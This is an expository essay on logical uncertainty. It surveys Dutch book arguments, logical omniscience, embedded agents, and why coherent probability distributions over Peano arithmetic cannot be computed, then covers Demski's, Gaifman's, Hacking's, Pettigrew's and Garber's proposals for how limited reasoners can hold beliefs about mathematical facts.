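# Logical uncertainty: how a reasoner with limited computation can hold beliefs about mathematical and empirical facts

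## Uncertainty about facts that thinking alone could settle

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. A person may know the rules of arithmetic but not whether a large number is prime, or have a program's full source code but not know what it will print. Standard probability theory handles most other kinds of ignorance well, but it cannot represent this kind. Philosophers and statisticians noticed this limitation in the middle of the twentieth century, and logicians and computer scientists have since tried to address it.

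*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduces the problem with a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. Someone who knows exactly which algorithm the computer runs can still be uncertain about its output for two different reasons. A coin toss that nobody in the room saw may have determined the input, or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, which the person has never worked out.

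Ignorance about how the coin landed is empirical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the state of the world that only observation can settle, however long one thinks. Once someone has looked at the coin, Bayes' theorem gives the rule for revising their other beliefs.

Ignorance about the digit is logical uncertainty. Here the closed room is no handicap. The definition of π already fixes the digit, so a person with enough paper and patience can find it without observing anything new. (It is not a deep mystery, either. An ordinary computer finds the digit in well under a second. What matters is that this person has not done the calculation.)

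Most real problems mix empirical and logical uncertainty. An engineer may not know how much traffic a bridge will carry, and may also not have solved the equations that give the stress for a known load. *New report*, a 2015 announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where the *Logical Induction* researchers worked, claims that most practical reasoning involves some logical uncertainty. Mathematicians face it too. When Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other, Garrabrant and his co-authors felt tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture, which puts that distance at 2. Bayes' theorem doesn't apply to the question of how much they should have raised it, though it seems the obvious tool.

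### Why a perfect Bayesian cannot be unsure of a digit

A probability, in this setting, is a number that expresses how confident a reasoner is in a claim. Philosophers also call it a credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives three axioms that credences should satisfy, where Pr(A) is the probability of A:

- Pr(A) ≥ 0 for every claim A.
- If A is a tautology, then Pr(A) = 1.
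- If A and B are incompatible, then Pr(A or B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B).

A tautology is a sentence that is true purely because of how words like "or" and "not" work, such as "it is raining or it is not raining". Some authors strengthen the second axiom to cover every logical truth, or even every necessary truth.

One consequence of these axioms does all the damage. Suppose that A implies B. Then B can hold in two incompatible ways, with A or without it, and since B always holds when A does, the case "B with A" is just A. So

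Pr(B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B and not A) ≥ Pr(A).

A reasoner must be at least as sure of a conclusion as of any premise that implies it. This requirement seems reasonable, since it would be an obvious mistake to give "the coin landed heads twice" a higher probability than "the coin landed heads the first time".

Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and suppose that φ is true. Then "if 1+1=2, then φ" is also a fact of arithmetic, so the rule above gives Pr(1+1=2) ≤ Pr(φ). Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning applies to "not φ", and the probability of φ must be 0. The rule therefore excludes 10%, which seems a sensible answer, along with every other number strictly between 0 and 1. The reasoner has not done the calculation that would show which extreme is correct.

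In its weakest form, the second axiom covers only tautologies, and "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" is not a tautology. A reasoner could therefore satisfy all three axioms and still put 10% on φ, but only if it is unsure of arithmetic itself. If φ is true, it has a proof that uses a finite number of axioms of arithmetic and logic. Call the conjunction of those axioms A. A implies φ, so a reasoner who is certain of A must be certain of φ too. Even the weakest form of the axiom is also too demanding for any real reasoner, because checking whether a sentence built from 100 independent parts is a tautology can take a table of 2^100 rows, and no known method is fast in every case.

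The axioms of probability require a reasoner to know every logical consequence of its beliefs, an assumption called logical omniscience. The assumption is harmless in classic problems about dice, urns and cards, where a competent person can see all the relevant consequences at once, but it fails when the consequences take work to find.

### The bookie who knows one more theorem

One could drop the rule that causes the problem. But according to the well-known Dutch book argument, anyone who breaks the axioms of probability can be led to accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss.

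The argument treats credences as prices. As the philosopher Alan Hajek explains it, having a credence of ½ in heads means valuing at 50 cents a bet that pays $1 on heads. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the reasoner, that together guarantee a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has a credence of 0.51 in both a claim and its negation. A bookie sells this person a $1 bet on each side, for $1.02 in all. Exactly one of the bets pays, so the customer gets back $1 and loses two cents whatever happens. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used arguments of this kind to support the probability axioms. The encyclopedia's entry *Bayesian Epistemology* describes them as a test for pragmatic self-defeat, since the customer loses money because of their own prices.

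Suppose a reasoner gives a probability of 10% to each of the ten possible values of the 87,653rd digit of π. These probabilities add up to 1, so the two-cent trick fails. But if the bookie has calculated the digit, he can pay the reasoner 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the digit has the value he found. The reasoner then loses 90 cents.

A bookie who had peeked at a coin could also win every time, but this would not be a Dutch book, because the reasoner would have won if the coin had landed the other way. The digit could not have been different. The reasoner's loss follows from mathematics alone, so it counts as guaranteed by the usual definition, even though the reasoner could not foresee it. Garrabrant and his co-authors credit this point to the philosopher Ellery Eells, who observed in 1990 that a bookie can run a Dutch book of de Finetti's kind by knowing one logical fact that the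 reasoner doesn't. A reasoner therefore needs logical omniscience to be completely safe from Dutch books.

A standard of rationality that every finite reasoner fails doesn't help distinguish good guesses from bad ones. The axioms set such a standard, because satisfying them requires knowing all of mathematics. They count a reasoner who puts 10% on each digit as incoherent, and a strict reader could accept that this reasoner really is irrational. But they also count as incoherent someone who puts 99% on the digit being a 9 for no reason, which is a worse guess than spreading the probability evenly.

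The problem has been recognized at least since the work of the statistician I. J. Good. His *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950) presented probability as the logic of degrees of belief rather than their psychology, which raises the question of what can reasonably be required of a limited thinker. Garrabrant and colleagues also credit Good with the idea of weakening the demand for coherence so that limited reasoners could meet it.

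In 1967 Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern Bayesian statistics, pointed out that a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π must compute that digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize. He asked, in a passage Hacking quotes, whether one could amend the theory to allow for the cost of thinking, or whether any such amendment would lead to paradox. Hacking replied that the difficulty concerns logical consequence in general, not just digits of π, and proposed a repair. Daniel Garber later proposed one for a related puzzle in the philosophy of science.

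Savage's version shows, as the derivation from 1+1=2 does not, that remaining ignorant of the digit can be the right choice. A reasoner with limited time should leave most calculations undone, so a theory for such reasoners has to specify what to believe about results they haven't calculated.

### Agents inside the world they reason about

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that logical uncertainty affects anyone who reasons about the physical world from within it, not only mathematicians and gamblers. They use two characters to make the case.

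Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. He can hold the whole game in his head, so he knows what every sequence of button presses would lead to. He can be unsure only about which game he is playing, so he keeps every possible game in his head and rules out those that would not have produced what he sees on the screen. All his uncertainty is therefore empirical.

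Emmy is part of the environment she is trying to influence, made of the same stuff as the rest of it, and much smaller than it is. Demski and Garrabrant call such a reasoner an embedded agent. Emmy cannot store a detailed and accurate model of her world, let alone one for every way the world might be. A bigger memory would not help, because the world includes her own head, and a fully detailed model of her head would need to be as big as the head. Crossing off possibilities works well for Alexei, but it requires a list of complete possibilities, which Emmy has no room to write down.

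Standard theories of rational behaviour mostly describe agents like Alexei. Demski and Garrabrant's formal example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI builds on a prediction method called Solomonoff induction and considers every environment that a program could simulate. No program can carry out AIXI's own calculations, so AIXI is computationally more powerful than any environment it considers.

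Size is only part of the problem, since even an enormous world can have a short description. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent smaller than its universe might know the true laws of physics and the exact starting conditions, yet be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. Such an agent has no empirical uncertainty left about which universe it lives in, but it is still ignorant of nearly everything that happens there because it is too small to run the laws forward. Chess is a simpler example. The rules and the opening position fit on a page and together determine whether White can force a win, yet a player can know both by heart without knowing the answer.

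Logical uncertainty also gets into ordinary learning from evidence. Bayes' theorem says that the probability of a hypothesis h after seeing evidence e is

Pr(h | e) = Pr(e | h) × Pr(h) / Pr(e).

The term Pr(e | h) is the probability of the evidence e if the hypothesis h is true. An agent that cannot work out what h predicts cannot calculate this probability.

A variation on the machine with the two wires can show what goes wrong. Suppose the box holds one of two programs, with even odds. Program 1 prints the parity of the 87,653rd digit of π, and program 2 prints the parity of the 87,654th. The machine prints "odd". An omniscient reasoner knows both digits and sees immediately whether the printout rules out a program. A reasoner who has calculated neither digit might give each program a 50% chance of printing "odd", in which case the odds stay even. Later this reasoner calculates the 87,653rd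 digit. If it is even, program 1 is ruled out. If it is odd, program 1 was certain to print "odd" while program 2 still had only a 50% chance, so the probability of program 1 rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

So a belief about a physical object, the contents of the box, has changed without a new observation of the box. This reasoning seems exactly right, but it uses 50% figures that the probability axioms don't allow. By the argument of the previous pages, each should have been 0 or 1 from the start. A reasoner who wants to learn about the world from a theory that is hard to calculate with needs some account of where such probabilities may come from.

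### Sentences, proofs and what no theory can decide

An account of logical uncertainty must assign probabilities to mathematical claims, so it needs a precise definition of a claim. Logicians use a formal language, which is a fixed set of symbols with grammatical rules for combining them. A sentence is a grammatical string of these symbols that makes a definite claim, such as "1+1=2" or the symbolic form of Goldbach's conjecture, "every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes".

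Axioms are sentences assumed without proof. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each either an axiom or derived from earlier sentences in the list by a fixed rule. One rule, inferring "B" from "A" and "if A then B", is enough for most purposes. A theory is a set of axioms together with its theorems, which are the sentences provable from those axioms.

The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA). Its axioms describe zero, the operation of adding one, addition and multiplication. They also include induction, the principle that if zero has some property, and whenever a number has it the next number does too, then every number has it. PA can also express statements about computer programs. A program that halts does so after a finite sequence of steps, which one can encode as a single large number, so "this program, given input 7, prints 0" becomes a sentence of arithmetic. PA can therefore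 express statements about both the output of the machine and the digit of π.

Something is computable if a program that always halts can calculate it to any desired precision. The digits of π are computable. A program can also list all the theorems of PA by checking every possible proof in order of length. But no program can take an arbitrary sentence and always determine in finite time whether it will ever appear on the list, so theoremhood in PA is not computable. If a sentence has not yet appeared, a person watching the list cannot in general tell whether it will.

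A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Consistency matters because, in ordinary logic, an inconsistent theory proves every sentence in its language. A theory is complete if, for every sentence in its language, it proves either the sentence or its negation.

Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, of 1931, shows that if a theory is consistent, contains enough arithmetic and has axioms that a program can list, then it neither proves nor refutes some sentences. So if PA is consistent, it can't settle every question of arithmetic, however long we searched for proofs. Adding an undecided sentence as a new axiom settles that sentence, but the enlarged theory meets the same conditions and has undecided sentences of its own. Demski and Garrabrant state the general result that a sufficiently rich theory has no computable extension that decides everything.

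Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove or refute any claim about a particular digit of π, so a reasoner that lists PA's theorems will eventually settle the claim. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, may be different. If it is false, some even number is a counterexample, and PA can prove this by checking every pair of smaller primes. If it is true, PA may or may not be able to prove it, so a reasoner that waits for a proof or refutation to appear in the list may wait forever.

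## Why consistent probabilities over arithmetic cannot be computed

A reasoner that had seen every theorem of Peano arithmetic (PA) would still need probabilities for the sentences that PA leaves undecided. The oldest formal approach to probabilities over mathematics describes what such a reasoner would believe once it had finished thinking. Garrabrant and colleagues trace this approach to a 1964 paper by the logician Haim Gaifman.

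No program can calculate which final beliefs are reasonable. Starting with final beliefs is odd when the problem is how to reason with too little time, but the hope was that knowing which ones are reasonable would help in finding a program to calculate them.

### Coherent distributions

A coherent distribution over PA gives every sentence φ of arithmetic a probability P(φ) between 0 and 1, and obeys two rules:

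- If PA proves φ, then P(φ) = 1.
- If PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

These are the ordinary axioms of probability with "theorem of PA" in place of "tautology". The post *No Good Logical Conditional Probability* gives an equivalent definition, which requires the probabilities of several sentences to add up to 1 whenever the theory proves that exactly one of them is true.

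PA proves or refutes every claim about a particular digit of π, so a coherent distribution gives each such claim a probability of 0 or 1. Only sentences that PA leaves undecided can have probabilities in between. The 10% that seemed reasonable for an uncalculated digit is therefore absent from the final state of belief, and a theory that allows it has to describe an earlier stage.

A coherent distribution can also be thought of as a probability distribution over completions of PA. A completion of PA is a consistent theory that contains all of PA's theorems and proves or disproves every sentence in the language. Because PA neither proves nor disproves some sentences, it has many completions, which differ on which of those sentences they include.

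Spreading a total weight of 1 over the completions gives a coherent distribution, where P(φ) is the total weight of the completions that contain φ. Every theorem has probability 1 because every completion contains it. If PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true, no completion contains both, so P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ). If the completions that contain an undecided sentence U have 70% of the weight, then P(U) = 0.7 and P(not U) = 0.3.

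To go in the other direction, list all the sentences of arithmetic as φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, and draw a tree that first forks into "φ₁" and "not φ₁", then forks each of these into "φ₂" and "not φ₂", and so on forever. A path of length n is a conjunction of n sentences, and P gives it a probability. At each fork, P divides the probability of the path so far between the two paths that continue it. Any path that PA refutes gets probability 0. An inconsistency always shows up after finitely many forks, because a proof of a contradiction uses only finitely many sentences. All the probability therefore falls on the infinite paths that PA never refutes, which are the completions of PA. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves this correspondence in full.

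### Demski's random theories

The two rules allow any division of the weight, including putting all of it on one completion. Abram Demski wanted a distribution over logical hypotheses that, like Solomonoff induction for sequences of bits, gives some weight to every hypothesis and more to the simpler ones. Applying Solomonoff induction directly would mean numbering the sentences and letting the nth bit record whether the nth sentence is true. As Demski explains in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), this method would still give some probability to "not A" after accepting A, because nothing in it connects the bits with logic.

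His alternative builds a theory at random:

1. Draw a sentence from a random grammar, which chooses each symbol with a fixed probability. Short sentences therefore come up more often than long ones.
2. If the sentence contradicts those already kept, throw it away. Otherwise keep it.
3. Go back to step 1, and never stop.

The probability of a sentence is the chance that the process eventually keeps it. For instance, if the process draws and keeps "everything has property Q", it will then discard "object 5 lacks Q" whenever it draws that sentence, and keep "object 5 has Q" the first time it draws that one.

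A theorem never contradicts a consistent set of sentences, and it has some chance of coming up at every draw, so the process eventually keeps it with probability 1. The process can't keep both a sentence and its negation, but with probability 1 it eventually keeps one of them, because at least one is always compatible with what it has kept so far. A run therefore produces a completion with probability 1, and the distribution is coherent because it is the lottery over completions described above, with weights determined by the draws. Putting the axioms of PA in the collection before the first draw gives beliefs about arithmetic.

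Demski hoped such a distribution would help formalise how people reason about mathematical conjectures. He also wanted it to be able to learn whole theories. Garrabrant and his co-authors credit him with being the first to state formally that a reasoner should give positive probability to any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, even if the list is infinite, as it is for PA.

Step 2 is the difficulty, because no program can always tell whether a set of sentences is consistent. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* notes that the exact process would need a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any given program will ever stop. Demski's practical version replaces the consistency check with a time-limited search. To estimate the probability of a sentence A, it draws sentences until either A or "not A" turns up. After each draw,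 it searches for a contradiction for time t and removes the latest sentence if it finds one. When the run ends, it records which of the two turned up, raises t, and starts again with an empty collection. The proportion of runs that end in A approaches the true P(A), because every contradiction can be found in finite time, so fewer and fewer runs contain a missed contradiction as t grows.

So a program can get closer and closer to Demski's distribution, but the distribution assigns some strange probabilities. *Results from MIRI's December Workshop* describes a reasoner who learns that some property Q holds for exactly 90% of the numbers from 1 to 10¹⁰⁰, and then considers an arbitrary number n in that range. The sensible probability that n has Q is 0.9, but Demski's distribution gives approximately 0.5. The process keeps whichever of "n has Q" and "n lacks Q" it draws first, and the 90% total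 does not affect that draw until the process has settled an astronomical number of other cases. The post *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* presents a later version, which draws random programs that print sentences, rather than drawing the sentences themselves.

### Following the water down the tree

The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted a system of probabilities for scientific hypotheses that could serve as the design for a "learning machine". He required a language rich enough for real science, which needs at least arithmetic, and probabilities that are in some sense accessible. Taking up his question, Mercier and colleagues prove that no coherent distribution over PA qualifies if "accessible" means computable, so that a program could calculate each probability to any requested precision.

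The proof uses the tree. Suppose that P is coherent and that a program can calculate it to any precision.

1. P(φ₁) and P(not φ₁) add up to 1, so at least one of them is above 0. Calculate both more and more precisely until one of them is definitely above 0, and choose that sentence. Call it ψ₁.
2. P(ψ₁ and φ₂) and P(ψ₁ and not φ₂) add up to P(ψ₁), which is above 0, so again at least one of them must be. Calculate both until one is definitely above 0, and let ψ₂ be φ₂ or "not φ₂" accordingly.
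3. Do the same for φ₃ and for every later sentence, always keeping the probability of the whole path above 0.

At every fork, the program only has to wait until one of two probabilities is visibly positive, which happens after a finite time. It never has to confirm that a probability is exactly 0. No finite calculation could do that, since a number that begins 0.000000 might have a nonzero digit further on.

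For every sentence of arithmetic, the chosen sentences ψ₁, ψ₂, ψ₃, … include either it or its negation. They are also consistent with PA. If they weren't, PA would refute the conjunction of finitely many of them, and that conjunction would have probability 0. But the program kept the probability of every such conjunction above 0. The chosen sentences also include all of PA's theorems, because choosing the negation of a theorem would have brought the conjunction's probability to 0. So they form a completion of PA.

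A program can also decide which sentences this completion contains. Running the first thousand steps, for example, shows whether it contains the thousandth sentence on the list. The chosen sentences would then be axioms that a program can list, for a consistent theory that contains PA and settles every question of arithmetic. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no such theory exists, so P doesn't exist either (assuming, as throughout, that PA is consistent).

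A quicker argument works for coherent distributions that give probability 1 only to theorems of PA. Every coherent distribution gives the theorems probability 1, so computing one of these would let us recognise the theorems, and theoremhood in PA is not computable. But a coherent distribution may also give probability 1 to sentences that PA can't prove, and then a probability of 1 no longer identifies a theorem. The argument from the tree covers those distributions too.

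The argument also rules out probabilities for which a program can compute only lower bounds that rise towards the true value, because at each fork the program just needs to confirm that a probability is above 0. Mercier and his co-authors therefore state their theorem for distributions that a program can approach steadily from below or from above, as well as for computable ones.

### Beliefs that are right only in the limit

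A program can still approach a coherent distribution if its estimates may go both up and down. Mercier and colleagues show this with a construction that goes back to the logician Solomon Feferman. The construction starts with PA and goes through a list of all sentences. It adds each sentence unless PA and the sentences already added refute it, in which case it adds the negation. The result is a completion of PA.

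A program can't carry out these steps exactly, because it can't determine whether a refutation will ever appear. But it can add each sentence provisionally and change its answer if a refutation turns up. The answer for the first sentence changes at most once. After that, the answer for the second can change at most once more, and so on down the list. Every answer therefore changes only finitely many times and then stays correct. A result that a program can reach this way is called limit-computable.

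Assigning probability 1 to this one completion gives a coherent distribution in which every sentence has probability 0 or 1. Bayes' rule can't change a probability of 0 or 1, so a reasoner using this distribution can't learn from evidence. Mercier and his co-authors therefore add predicates for empirical facts to the language, build several completions from different starting assumptions about those facts, and take a weighted average. The average is still coherent and limit-computable, and evidence can change it.

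Even so, they call distributions of this kind "wholly unsatisfying". Suppose the program's estimate for a sentence has been 0.83 for a year. The final value might be 0.83, or the program might find a refutation tomorrow and drop the estimate to 0.1. We cannot bound the error from what the program has done so far, or even tell whether the estimate is too high or too low. Demski's sampling procedure has the same defect.

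A limit-computable distribution comes with no rate at which its error shrinks, so the use of limits in statistics does not justify relying on it. Many statistical methods have guarantees only as the sample size goes to infinity, and people use them on samples of a few hundred. But Mercier and colleagues argue that large-sample theory also gives the rate at which the error shrinks, and that sensible scientists trust a method on finite data only if that rate is reasonable. Caring more about conditional probabilities than about the starting distribution does not help, because each conditional probability is a ratio of two limit-computable probabilities and so is also known only in the limit.

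This seems right as an objection to using limit computability as the only standard. It doesn't show that every program that approaches a coherent distribution gives bad estimates along the way. Some may give quite good estimates, but that would have to come from some property besides convergence.

### When all the instances are in

Coherence alone only weakly constrains a reasoner's beliefs about general claims. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, is an example. PA proves each true instance, so if the conjecture is true, a coherent distribution gives every instance probability 1. It may still give the conjecture a low probability if PA can't prove it.

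The Gaifman condition forbids this. For any property φ, it requires that

P(φ holds for every number) = the limit, as n grows, of P(φ holds for 0, 1, 2, …, n).

The left side cannot exceed the right, because the general claim implies each of the finite ones. If the left side is smaller, the difference is the probability the reasoner gives to the possibility that φ holds for 0, 1, 2 and every other number one could name, but "φ holds for every number" is false.

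Some completions of PA contain such combinations. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't prove the sentence "no proof in PA ends in 0=1", although it can prove of each particular proof that it doesn't end that way. Some completion therefore includes all of these individual results together with the claim that a proof of 0=1 exists. This completion is wrong about the ordinary numbers, and the Gaifman condition gives it probability zero.

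The condition also has a lot to do with learning from examples. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a general claim after its first n instances have come out true is

P(general claim | first n instances) = P(general claim) / P(first n instances).

Suppose the reasoner initially gives the general claim a probability of 0.2. After it sees the first n instances hold, its confidence in the claim is 0.2 divided by the probability it initially gave to all n holding. If that initial probability falls towards 0.2 as n grows, the reasoner's confidence approaches 1. If it falls only towards 0.4, the reasoner's confidence never rises above one half, however many instances it sees.

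Demski's distribution gets stuck in this way. "There is an exception somewhere" is consistent with any finite number of favourable instances, so the chance that the random process keeps it doesn't approach zero as those instances accumulate. Demski acknowledges the problem, noting that the behaviour fits the semantics of first-order logic, which can't exclude the peculiar completions, but seems undesirable in other cases.

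In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), Hutter, Ng and colleagues sought a starting distribution that reduces to ordinary deduction when probabilities are 0 or 1, allows Bayesian learning, and can confirm general hypotheses from their instances. They worked in higher-order logic, a richer language that can describe functions of functions.

For such a distribution, the bottom of the fraction in the formula above must approach the top, which is the Gaifman condition, and the top must not be 0. Hutter and his co-authors ensure the second with what they call the Cournot condition, after the principle that an event of probability zero is impossible. The strong form of this condition would require a positive probability for every sentence that is true under some interpretation. That conflicts with the Gaifman condition, which gives probability 0 to sentences like "a proof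 of 0=1 exists" that are true only under the peculiar interpretations. They therefore require a positive probability only for sentences that are true under some well-behaved interpretation, in which any two different functions have different values at some argument the language can name. They prove that a distribution can confirm every general hypothesis that holds in some such interpretation if and only if it satisfies both conditions, and they construct one that does.

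### Probability collapses into truth

The Gaifman condition is far too strong over arithmetic. Mercier and colleagues prove that any coherent distribution over PA that satisfies it assigns probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. The proof is by induction on the complexity of sentences.

PA correctly settles every claim that a finite calculation can check, such as "7 is prime", so the probabilities of these claims match the truth. The same holds for sentences of the form "some number has property φ", where a calculation can check φ for each number. If such a sentence is true, PA can prove it from an example, so it gets probability 1. If it is false, PA refutes every instance, so "one of 0, 1, …, n has φ" has probability 0 for every n, and by the Gaifman condition the whole sentence has probability 0. The probabilities of sentences of the form "every number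 has φ" also match the truth, because each is the negation of "some number lacks φ". The argument can be repeated with another "some number" in front of these sentences, and every sentence of arithmetic is equivalent to one reached this way.

A reasoner with these beliefs has no uncertainty left about mathematics. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines the set of arithmetical truths, so no formula can define the reasoner's probabilities. Every limit-computable distribution has a defining formula, so the Gaifman condition excludes even programs that keep revising their answers toward the correct probabilities without giving an error bound.

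Gaifman encountered this problem himself in a framework he developed with Marc Snir in 1982, which assigns probabilities over languages that contain arithmetic plus some empirical predicates. Such languages can express claims like "the nth observed swan is white". Because Gaifman and Snir were interested in uncertainty about empirical facts, they fixed the meaning of the arithmetical part and gave every arithmetical truth probability 1. Mercier and his co-authors show that fixing the domain in this way already implies the Gaifman condition, because if the only numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, any exception to a general claim must be one of them.

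Gaifman and Snir knew that their distributions were undefinable. They proposed calling a distribution definable if a formula gives its values on simple empirical sentences, since those values determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that these simple sentences contain almost no arithmetic, even though arithmetic was the reason for having a rich language. The objection matters if one wants a machine to reason about mathematics, but someone who cares only about empirical questions, such as those about swans, and is willing to idealise the mathematics away can accept the proposal.

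Hutter and colleagues defend working with limits in a different way. They say it is usually easier to prove a result about the infinite case first and then improve on it, and that the infinite case can guide the search for good finite methods. But their own distribution has no computable approximation, according to Garrabrant and colleagues, who cite a result by Will Sawin and Demski.

### Asking for a little less

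Sawin and Demski proved their result at a workshop in July 2013, and MIRI released the report in December 2014. They studied the effect of requiring certainty only about the simplest kind of general claim.

A Π₁ sentence, such as Goldbach's conjecture, says that every number has a certain property that a calculation can check. A Π₂ sentence says that for every number there is another number such that the two together pass such a check. The twin prime conjecture is a Π₂ sentence because it says that for every number there is a larger one that begins a pair of primes two apart.

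Sawin and Demski consider probabilities that a program approaches in the limit. They assume that these probabilities satisfy some plausible coherence properties and converge to 1 for every true Π₁ sentence as the examples accumulate. These assumptions imply that some short, true Π₂ sentences get arbitrarily low probabilities in the limit. The failure is worse because the sentences are short, so a reasonable suspicion of complicated claims can't explain it.

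This happens because coherence requires that a conclusion never get a lower probability than a premise that implies it, and that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. If a Π₂ sentence is false, there is a number for which no partner passes the check. The statement that this particular number has no such partner is a true Π₁ sentence, so it gets probability 1. It implies the negation of the Π₂ sentence, so the negation also gets probability 1 and the Π₂ sentence gets 0.

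If every true Π₂ sentence got at least 1%, a program could sort the true ones from the false ones. It would answer "true" whenever the current estimate was above half a percent and "false" otherwise, and its answer for each sentence would eventually settle on the correct one. But by a standard theorem, no program can do this for all Π₂ sentences, even if it may change each answer any finite number of times. So some true Π₂ sentence gets less than 1%, and the same argument works for any other positive threshold.

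The natural compromise, keeping the Gaifman condition for claims like Goldbach's conjecture and giving it up for harder ones, leaves a reasoner nearly certain that some true sentences are false. This is worse than a blind guess, and probabilities in mathematics were meant to improve on blind guesses where proof is unavailable.

### Inconsistent on every finite day

A program could give a probability to every sentence each day and improve its answers the next day. Its beliefs on any one day would be computable, so by the argument from the tree they would be incoherent, meaning that they break the rules of probability. This would be true every day, even if the beliefs gradually approached a coherent distribution, which no program can compute.

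A reasoner that can be built must have computable beliefs. Requiring those beliefs to become coherent in the limit puts almost no constraint on them before then. Garrabrant and his colleagues give the example of a program that outputs a single number when its input is 7. A reasoner might assign 100% to the output being 0 and 100% to its being 1, and correct these beliefs only after running the program. Its beliefs could still be coherent in the limit, but a sensible reasoner would notice much earlier that the program can't output both numbers.

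Demski suggested that approximations to his distribution might behave better than this. If a sentence's proof is too long to find in the available time, his procedure treats the sentence like any unproved one, and its probability depends on how well it fits the evidence and the logical connections found so far. A general claim should then tend to gain probability as its instances are confirmed, even without a proof. Demski added that making this precise requires further assumptions about the approximation.

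Mercier and colleagues also end by looking for a middle ground. A program could easily assign probabilities to sentences if it ignored all the logical relations between them, but then there would be little point in using a logical language. They suggest that a reasoner need not know every theorem, but should be certain of B once it has learned both A and that A implies B.

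## Updating beliefs as theorems are proved

The idea that a reasoner need respect only the implications it has proved so far goes back at least to 1967, when the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a standard of this kind in reply to Savage's puzzle about the remote digit of π. Such a reasoner can condition on a new theorem as it would on a new observation, by discarding the possibilities the theorem rules out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. This is the most natural repair to the standard theory, since it keeps Bayes' rule and changes only the list of possibilities.

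### Worlds not yet ruled out

By the Dutch book argument, a reasoner is irrational if their bets lose money in every possible world. Hacking saw that this requires logical omniscience only if "possible" means logically possible. He instead counted a world as possible for a reasoner until they know it isn't the actual one. For someone who doesn't know the 87,653rd digit of π, ten kinds of world are possible in this sense, one for each value of the digit, even though nine of them are mathematically impossible. They can therefore coherently assign a probability of 10% to each value.

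Eells's bookie, who knows one more theorem than his customer, can still take the customer's money. But the customer would have won the bet in nine of the ten kinds of world that were possible as far as they knew, so by Hacking's standard they are no more irrational than someone who bets on a coin against a man who has peeked at it. Whether this answers Eells depends on the purpose of the Dutch book argument. If the argument is meant as a warning against losing money, the warning still applies. If it is meant to test whether a person's beliefs are self-defeating, it requires a loss the person could have foreseen.

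In *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, Pettigrew (2020) sides with Hacking. For Pettigrew, being rational means doing one's best with limited resources and from a limited point of view, so the worlds that matter are the ones that one's own observation and reasoning haven't eliminated. Counting only the actual world would make everyone who chose a losing bet irrational, which is clearly wrong. Counting every world consistent with all necessary truths is still too strict, because a person may lack the evidence for some of those truths. For example, someone can know the names Stokely Carmichael and Kwame Ture without knowing that they belong to the same man, and so may not realize that one couldn't have had a teacher the other lacked.

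Hacking was mainly concerned with beliefs at a single time. Pettigrew extends the idea to learning, which he treats as eliminating worlds, whether by looking or by thinking. Seeing a goat eliminates the worlds with no goat there, and finishing a truth table eliminates the worlds in which the formula is false. His example is a first-year logic student checking Peirce's law, (((p → q) → p) → p), which is a tautology. The student starts out unsure and grows more confident as each of the four rows comes out true. Under the standard axioms, the student must be certain before checking the first row, but the student seems to be doing everything right.

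This freedom needs a limit. If a reasoner who has made no inferences may count any world as possible, then one of those worlds may make "it is raining" true, "it is windy" true and "it is raining and windy" false, and the reasoner could assign almost any probabilities. Pettigrew looks for a limit in Good's 1967 theorem that, roughly, free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. A person can then be criticised for not knowing a logical fact if working it out would have been worth the trouble. Savage's bettor has an excuse, because computing the digit would be more trouble than the prize is worth. Logical omniscience is still required of an ideal agent with unlimited computation and memory, which would have no such excuse.

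### Uncertainty about an entailment

Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) built a more definite version. Garber preferred to think of Bayesian theory as a pocket calculator, into which a scientist enters only the sentences relevant to the problem at hand. He rejected the picture of it as a scientific robot with one language for everything it might ever need to say.

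Suppose the sentences are a hypothesis h, some evidence e, and "h entails e". Garber treats all three as atomic, ignoring their internal structure. The possible worlds are then the eight ways of marking the three sentences true or false. Coherence still requires certainty about tautologies such as "h or not h", but it allows any probability for "h entails e", because that sentence is true in four of the worlds and false in the other four.

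So far nothing connects "h entails e" with entailment. Garber therefore adds a condition:

Pr(A and B and "A entails B") = Pr(A and "A entails B").

Garber's condition means that the reasoner gives zero probability to worlds where A is true, A entails B, and B is false. Someone who learns both A and "A entails B" must then be certain of B. Garber proves that this condition doesn't bring omniscience back, even though it restores part of the meaning that the calculator ignored. At least one coherent set of probabilities satisfies the condition and gives every entailment sentence a probability strictly between 0 and 1, except those saying that a tautology entails a contradiction.

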